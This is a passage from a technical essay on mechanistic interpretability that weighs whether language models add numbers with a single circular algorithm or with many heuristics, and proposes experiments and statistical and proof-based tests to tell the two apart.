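Another problem is that the attribution graph for 36 + 59 describes a replacement network that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how reliable such replacements are in five families of open models, by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst cases, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79 on average across layers, where 1 means identical features. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the model, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token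 after 21 percent of such small rewordings.

They then used formal verification, which proves a limit for every input in a region instead of testing examples. For a transcoder, the limit is a number $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

for every vector $h$ in the region. Here TC is the transcoder, and the left-hand side is the largest difference in any coordinate between its output and the MLP's. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent for a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2.

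Such a guarantee would make an attribution graph more trustworthy but would not identify the algorithm, because the limit applies to the replacement's outputs, not to the steps that produce them.

### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can rule out more explanations by setting stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations is enough, because this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. The same caution applies to comparing explanations of arithmetic by size. A system of 339 rules is much more compact than a table with half a million entries, but a difference between 28 neurons and 30 would be weak evidence for the smaller explanation.

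*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should also state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers who use activation patching, for example, assume that the chosen components include every route by which the information travels, that the patch doesn't activate a route that is normally unused, and that the measured output reflects the property in question. The second assumption may not hold in the steering experiments of Feucht and colleagues, since they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size.

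Another option is to allow only linear mappings. Attention heads and neurons take weighted sums of the residual stream, so later layers can easily use information that lies along fixed directions. A linear search can still find circles if it has enough directions. The six circles in Llama 3.1 8B need eleven directions, two for each circle except the one with period 2, whose two positions fit on a line. The search for sums used up to 16 directions. A linear search could still miss information, because small recurrent networks sometimes store it in ways that no linear mapping recovers. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found such a case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

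With suitable restrictions, it is even possible to prove that an explanation is nearly unique. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) considers models in which hidden factors influence observed variables. Under certain linearity conditions, two such models with the same observable mechanisms must have the same hidden factors, except that each factor $z$ may appear as

$$\alpha z + \beta$$

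with $\alpha$ not equal to 0. An experimenter could not tell whether a factor holds the value 158 or 2 × 158 + 3, but could exclude the possibility that it holds only the last digit. Whether a language model doing arithmetic meets these conditions is a separate question.

The choice is also narrower when researchers compare a few specific proposals instead of searching through all possible algorithms. The Clock and column subtraction imply different intermediate values, so they predict different answers when an experimenter changes those values. A bag of heuristics makes such predictions only once someone has specified its rules and their weights. Until then, its supporters can add a rule to fit almost any result, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it than for the Clock.

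## Experiments that could separate one algorithm from many shortcuts

An experiment can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results. Much of the evidence on arithmetic fits both a single algorithm and a bag of heuristics. Baeumel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

Removing one type of neuron doesn't separate the two explanations, because a single algorithm can produce the same pattern of errors as many shortcuts. Nikankin and colleagues found that removal mainly hurt accuracy on prompts that fit the neurons' label, as expected if the model uses an ensemble of rules. But suppose a model adds two numbers below 100 with one systematic algorithm, which estimates the size of the sum and separately looks up its last digit, using one unit for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits.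 Deleting the unit for 7 and 5 would break 37 + 45 and the 99 other sums whose numbers end in 7 and 5, in that order, but would leave the remaining 9,900 sums unaffected.

Finding an algorithm's intermediate values with a probe is not enough to show that the model uses the algorithm either. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) studied a transformer on an arithmetic task with a known step-by-step solution. Linear probes recovered its intermediate values, but the route the researchers traced to the output did not carry them.

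### Making both accounts commit

Researchers have already carried out parts of the design proposed below. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the same sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used.

The experiments need specific predictions from each account. For the single algorithm, we assume that the model places numbers on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, adds on each circle, and chooses the answer that best fits all six circles and a rough estimate of the sum's size. For the ensemble, we use the heuristic labels from Nikankin and colleagues and measure how strongly each rule promotes its answers on half of the sums. The predictions then cover the other half.

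Researchers would also be wise to try every test on networks whose method is known, such as the three toy programs that add using a lookup table, angles and voting rules, respectively. A test that gives the same result for all three will not settle whether Llama uses one algorithm or many shortcuts.

### Shifting the last digit everywhere

The first experiment shifts the model's encoding of one operand's last digit by the same amount on every prompt. For 37 + 45, the researcher rotates the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by three steps at the position of the 37, and leaves the circles with longer periods and the encoded size unchanged. The last digit of the sum should change from 2 to 5 while the size stays near 82, so the model should answer 85. A shift of seven steps should give 79 rather than 89, because 79 is closer to 82.

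If the model uses one algorithm, the same rotation should work about equally well for small and large sums, with and without a carry, and for round and ordinary numbers. The model's mistakes should also shift by three, so a sum it wrongly answers as 81 should now get 84. If the model uses separately learned rules, the rotation should work better on some sums than on others, because some rules use the last digit while others use ranges or whole-number patterns. A shift of three would move 97, 98 and 99 past 99, so the 300 sums that start with them need separate treatment.

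A low success rate would not by itself count against an algorithm. The model may hold a second copy of the last digit elsewhere, which later layers can use to undo the change. The comparison between regions is more informative than the overall rate if the second copy is equally strong in every region. The rotated vector may also be unlike any that the model normally produces. To control for this, the researcher can take the three circles' coordinates from a real 40 instead of calculating them, and rotate a random set of directions by an equal amount.

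Feucht and colleagues ran something close to this when they steered the circles towards chosen sums, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the results varied between prompts. They changed only the periods that overlapped with the directions they had found for each task, which left out period 50 for weekdays. They also changed the sum rather than an operand, which tests how the model reads out an answer but not how it adds. Running the experiment both ways, once changing the sum and once changing an operand, would show which of these steps is uneven.

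The experiment distinguishes a system that covers every case from a patchwork of shortcuts, but it doesn't identify how that system works. Uniform success would not prove that the model uses rotation, because a complete table of last digits would produce the same result.

### One template for many neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, using 27 adjustable parameters per neuron, or 123,849 in total. Describing almost 46 million neuron values with that many parameters is a real achievement, but each neuron has its own parameters, and nothing in the formula requires the neurons to work together.

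A stricter template would tie each neuron's output to its input. For a gated neuron, it could be

$$\alpha(a,b) = r\cos\frac{2\pi(a-s_A)}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi(b-s_B)}{T}$$

where $T$ is the period, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are shifts, and $r$ is the strength. The template also requires the neuron to promote answers near $s_A+s_B$. That leaves four adjustable numbers per neuron, or 112 for the 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues identified. Small models show that such a link can be very tight. In the network of Yip and colleagues, a straight line relating input angles to output angles had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

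The competing template gives each neuron one activation when its rule holds and another when it doesn't. The two templates sometimes make clearly different predictions. For example, Nikankin and colleagues label neuron 3168 in layer 30 "the result is 5" and "the result is between 4 and 6". A wave with period 10 that peaks at 5 would peak again at 15 and 25, where neither rule holds.

Researchers would fit both templates on half of the sums, insert the templates' values on the other half, and compare the resulting accuracy. If the model uses one algorithm, the shared template should lose little accuracy. If it uses an ensemble, the rule template should be more accurate than the shared one when both have the same number of adjustable values.

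A flexible template might fit anything, so the researcher should repeat the fit with the numbers in random order. Other neurons might compensate for a bad fit, so the researcher should replace all the important neurons at once. A poor result for the product formula would be evidence against only this version of angle addition. In plain sums, both factors of all 28 neurons depend on both operands, so the template may need an extra wave in each factor.

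### Different numbers, same sum

In this range, 83 ordered pairs add up to 82, including 37 + 45 and 40 + 42. Stolfo and colleagues swapped late MLP outputs between sums with equal results and saw little effect. But both the single-algorithm and bag-of-heuristics accounts predict this, because a rule about the result would fire for either pair.

Swapping only some of the neurons in layer 18 would be more revealing. Six of them have period 5, and according to Feucht and colleagues, their contributions point to the right remainder only in combination. If the model adds on circles, it should still answer 82 to 37 + 45 when a researcher replaces only these six activations with those from 40 + 42. It should also answer 82 when the six come from 20 + 17, because 37 and 82 both leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Replacing only three of the six should do more damage, because contributions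 from two different calculations would no longer combine to point to the right remainder.

If the model uses a collection of independent rules, the damage from swapping neurons should depend on how many are swapped and how much each contributes, not on whether they form a complete group. A suitable control would therefore be to swap six neurons with different periods but a similar total contribution.

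Later layers can still read the operands, so they might repair a bad swap. Measuring the period-5 circle directly after layer 18 would show the damage before any repair. Familiar sums such as 41 + 41 may also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to the method, so the swaps should cover all 83 pairs. The same data would show whether confidence depends on the difference between the operands, as it would under the Pizza algorithm.

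Researchers have not yet reported this partial swap. It comes closest to testing what the word "bag" claims, namely that the neurons work independently.

### Predicting the exact wrong answers

Ablation becomes much more informative if an account predicts which wrong answers will appear. Suppose again that each of the six circles adds $\cos(2\pi d/T)$ to the score of an answer at distance $d$ from the correct one, and that all circles have equal weight. Removing one circle leaves the correct answer in first place but narrows its lead. Reversing the circle's sign goes further. The correct answer's score drops from 6 to 4, and specific wrong answers overtake it:

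| Period reversed | Distance of the new top answers | Their score | Answers to 37 + 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5.06 | 81 or 83 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.89 | 80 or 84 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.27 | 78 or 86 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.12 | 72 or 92 |
| 50 | 20 | 5.12 | 62 or 102 |

These figures use equal weights for simplicity. A real test would use the strength of each circle in the model, measured beforehand.

Removing neurons with period 2 is a poor way to separate the accounts. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with this period, probability moved to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as it would if an ensemble lost its rules for odd and even results. Removing neurons with period 10 is a better test. Suppose the correct answer is 82. Losing only the last-digit rules would not make a model favour 78 and 86 over 80 and 84, which are also even and are closer to 82. A model that computes on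 circles would favour 78 and 86 because they are nearer to 82 on the circle with period 5.

Reversed activations may be ones that the model never produces. For period 10, the researcher can instead take the group's natural activations from a sum such as 42 + 45, because its answer, 87, lies exactly opposite 82 on that circle. Reversing random neurons with the same total strength would show how much damage comes from the disturbance alone. If the other layers hold backup copies of the circle, the predicted answers may gain probability without becoming the top answer, so the researcher should record the scores of all answers.

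Riemenschneider and Frank ran a simpler version on small transformers trained on modular addition and subtraction. The models still performed well when only the average and five wave components of the MLP's activations were kept. Removing just those five components made the models fail, so the components were both sufficient and necessary. Listing the models' wrong answers would test the algorithm more directly.

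### Mapping what the algorithm leaves unexplained

If an algorithm explains 90 percent of a model's accuracy, the model may be using only that algorithm, but imprecisely, or it may be using other methods as well. The unexplained 10 percent can help show which. The researcher would replace the neurons with the shared template, calculate how much the correct answer's lead shrinks for each of the 10,000 sums, and plot the results as a heat map with one operand on each axis.

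If the model has a single, slightly imprecise algorithm, the gaps should either be scattered or follow from its known weaknesses, such as imprecision on a particular circle. If the model also uses shortcuts, the gaps should match the shortcuts' shapes: squares for ranges of operands, stripes for last digits, or a diagonal line for equal operands. The rule list should then predict the gaps on unseen sums better than a shuffled list does.

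Two existing results are a starting point. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models perform worse when both numbers are large. When Feucht and colleagues used only the 28 neurons in layer 18, the extra errors also involved mostly large numbers. If missing neurons with long periods are the cause, adding them should close the accuracy gap evenly.

The full model is already less accurate on large sums, which may be rarer in its training text. The map should therefore show the change in accuracy from the full model rather than the accuracy that remains. Deleting random neurons until overall accuracy falls by the same amount would produce a second map, showing which gaps appear after any kind of damage.

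### Causal scrubbing

General standards for testing explanations are stricter than most of the tests that researchers have applied to arithmetic. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test every part of an explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of quantities and matches each quantity to a component of the model. An algorithm then works backwards from the output, taking each component's activation from a random input for which the explanation gives the matching quantity the same value. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation get activations from any input.

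Suppose the proposed explanation is that one group of neurons encodes only the last digit of the sum and another encodes only the sum rounded to the nearest ten. While the model computes 37 + 45, researchers could replace the first group's activations with those from 11 + 1 and the second group's with those from 40 + 43. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer 82.

Redwood Research prefers random activations to zeros or averages because the component actually produces such activations and they preserve its normal variation. The method is demanding. A fairly general explanation of how a small transformer checks whether brackets are balanced kept 88 percent of the performance, and a more detailed version kept 72 percent. The standard explanation of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text kept only 35 percent. This rose to 86 percent when the researchers added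 several more information routes to the explanation.

Causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation groups inputs correctly, but it doesn't test how the model gets from one value to the next, which is an important limitation for arithmetic. A lookup table and a circular representation that both produce the last digit of the sum group the 10,000 prompts in the same way, so the test cannot distinguish them at that point. It also requires exactly equal values, which makes it poorly suited to an angle that the model encodes only approximately. Interchange interventions have an advantage here because they test predictions about how an answer will change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory behind them, in which an algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network's low-level details.

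Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that it was unclear whether an explanation with a score such as 50 percent is mostly right or nearly useless. Shlegeris also said that the poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. But a researcher who applied the method to explanations of small modular-addition models reported that the explanations held up quite well. An equivalent test of the circles in Llama 3.1 8B would show how far explanations of pretrained models fall short of that.

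### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores on a random prompt, the condition is $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1.
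- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added.

Of the six circuits tested, the two in transformers that researchers had built from known programs passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The remaining two, both in GPT-2 Small, passed none. One of these, which picks years later than a given year, worked equally well without about half of its connections.

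These circuits still matched the model far better than random ones did. The two GPT-2 circuits matched it more closely than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections.

Shi and colleagues' knock-out result is the most relevant to arithmetic. In the two GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they replaced the missing values with values from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from a knock-out is not enough to judge a circuit. The same applies to knock-outs of heuristic neurons.

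The independence test could also detect backup components. Llama 3.1 8B still solves some additions without the 28 neurons in layer 18. If its confidence on those sums without the neurons rises and falls with the full model's, other components must carry much of the same information. But none of these tests identifies an algorithm, because an ideal circuit could implement either a lookup table or the Clock algorithm.

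### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove that it reaches a certain accuracy. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof can be. This bears on the dispute because a proof about one formula can cover many inputs at once, while a proof about unrelated rules has to deal with each rule.

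They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to. The simplest proof runs a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work, and assume the worst about anything it leaves out:

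| Proof | Calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guaranteed accuracy falls as the proof gets shorter because the explanation doesn't match the weights exactly. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, however it was found, because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well.

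Yip and colleagues extended the approach to MLPs in their modular-addition models, where the neurons act like rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and on the position of its neuron. If $n$ neurons divide the full circle evenly, the total error is at most

$$n \cdot 2\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} |x|\,dx = \frac{2\pi^2}{n}$$

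For 128 neurons, the bound is about 0.15. It holds for every pair of numbers and every possible answer, so nobody has to run the 3,481 inputs.

For the real neurons, which are not perfectly even, the proven upper bound on relative error was between 48 and 70 percent, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3 to 5 percent. Any bound below 100 percent shows that the explanation captures something real. Yip and colleagues attribute the large difference between the bound and the true error to gaps and overlaps between the rectangles that partly cancel, which they don't know how to account for efficiently. In 100 of their 151 models, all the neurons matched the explanation's basic pattern of frequencies. Where the true errors in those models were small, the median bound was 40 percent.

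Applying this to a language model would be much harder. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound if a proof has to assume the worst combination, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers across which they could compound. In one attempt, approximating each of four weight matrices separately made the guarantee worthless, even though the actual error was small. Running all 10,000 sums would take little compute and prove the model's accuracy in this range, so a shorter proof would be useful mainly to measure how well we understand the model. A realistic first goal might be a bound for the 28 neurons in layer 18, which would cover the circles but not the conversion into an answer.

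### Fixing the choices in advance

Even a well-designed test leaves many decisions to the researcher. *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, measured how much these decisions matter. It searched for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to name the recipient in sentences about giving, while varying seven decisions, including the search method, the type of ablation, the performance measure and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

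Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, was that the behaviour involves many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28 percent, was that it involves a few components, mainly in late layers.

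Using the same performance measure, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the location alone still differed 27 percent of the time. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38 percent, so the searches did find something real. But the circuits agreed hardly more than chance on which sentences they got right, so they were not just different versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found for copying. The study covers one small model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model had not yet taken place.

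Research on arithmetic involves similar choices, such as the labelling threshold Nikankin and colleagues used and the cut-off Feucht and colleagues used to select neurons. These choices are reasonable and openly reported, but a researcher who favoured either account could probably find settings that support it. Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same test, which makes the problem worse.

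Researchers should publish their plan before running the experiments. *Explanation Multiplicity* fixed its thresholds before the main experiment and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. For the sums from 0 to 99, researchers from both sides could agree on the regions, periods, rule list, controls and performance measure, and each side could state which result would count against its own account. They might decide, for example, that a difference of more than 20 percentage points between regions in the shifting experiment counts as uneven. They should also run every reasonable alternative setting and report how many lead to the same conclusion.

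### Predictions and results so far

| Test | One algorithm predicts | Many shortcuts predict | Present result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one type of neuron | Losses mainly on matching prompts | The same | Losses mainly on matching prompts; cannot separate the accounts |
| Shift the last digit by a fixed amount | Similar success in all regions | Success varies with the rules that apply | Feucht and colleagues steered sums with circles ten times their normal size; success varied between prompts |
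| Replace neurons with one template | Little loss from a shared formula | Less loss from a list of rules | Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 75% in GPT-J with a separate fit for each neuron; no comparison with rules |
| Swap neurons between equal sums | Complete groups can be swapped safely, partial groups cannot | Damage depends on the number and strength of the neurons | Not yet run for groups of neurons |
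| Reverse one period | Specific errors, such as 78 or 86 instead of 82 for period 10 | Errors follow the rules that remain | Removing period 2 favours neighbouring answers, which fits both accounts; other periods not yet run |
| Map the unexplained accuracy | Scattered gaps or known weak points | Gaps shaped like the rules | More errors on large numbers; cause unclear |
| Causal scrubbing | Performance survives with a few quantities, such as last digit and size | Performance survives only with a long list of properties | Held up in small modular-addition models; not yet run on the circles in Llama |
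| Compact proof | A short proof gives a useful guarantee | The proof grows with the number of rules | Yip and colleagues proved useful bounds in small models; none yet for a large language model |
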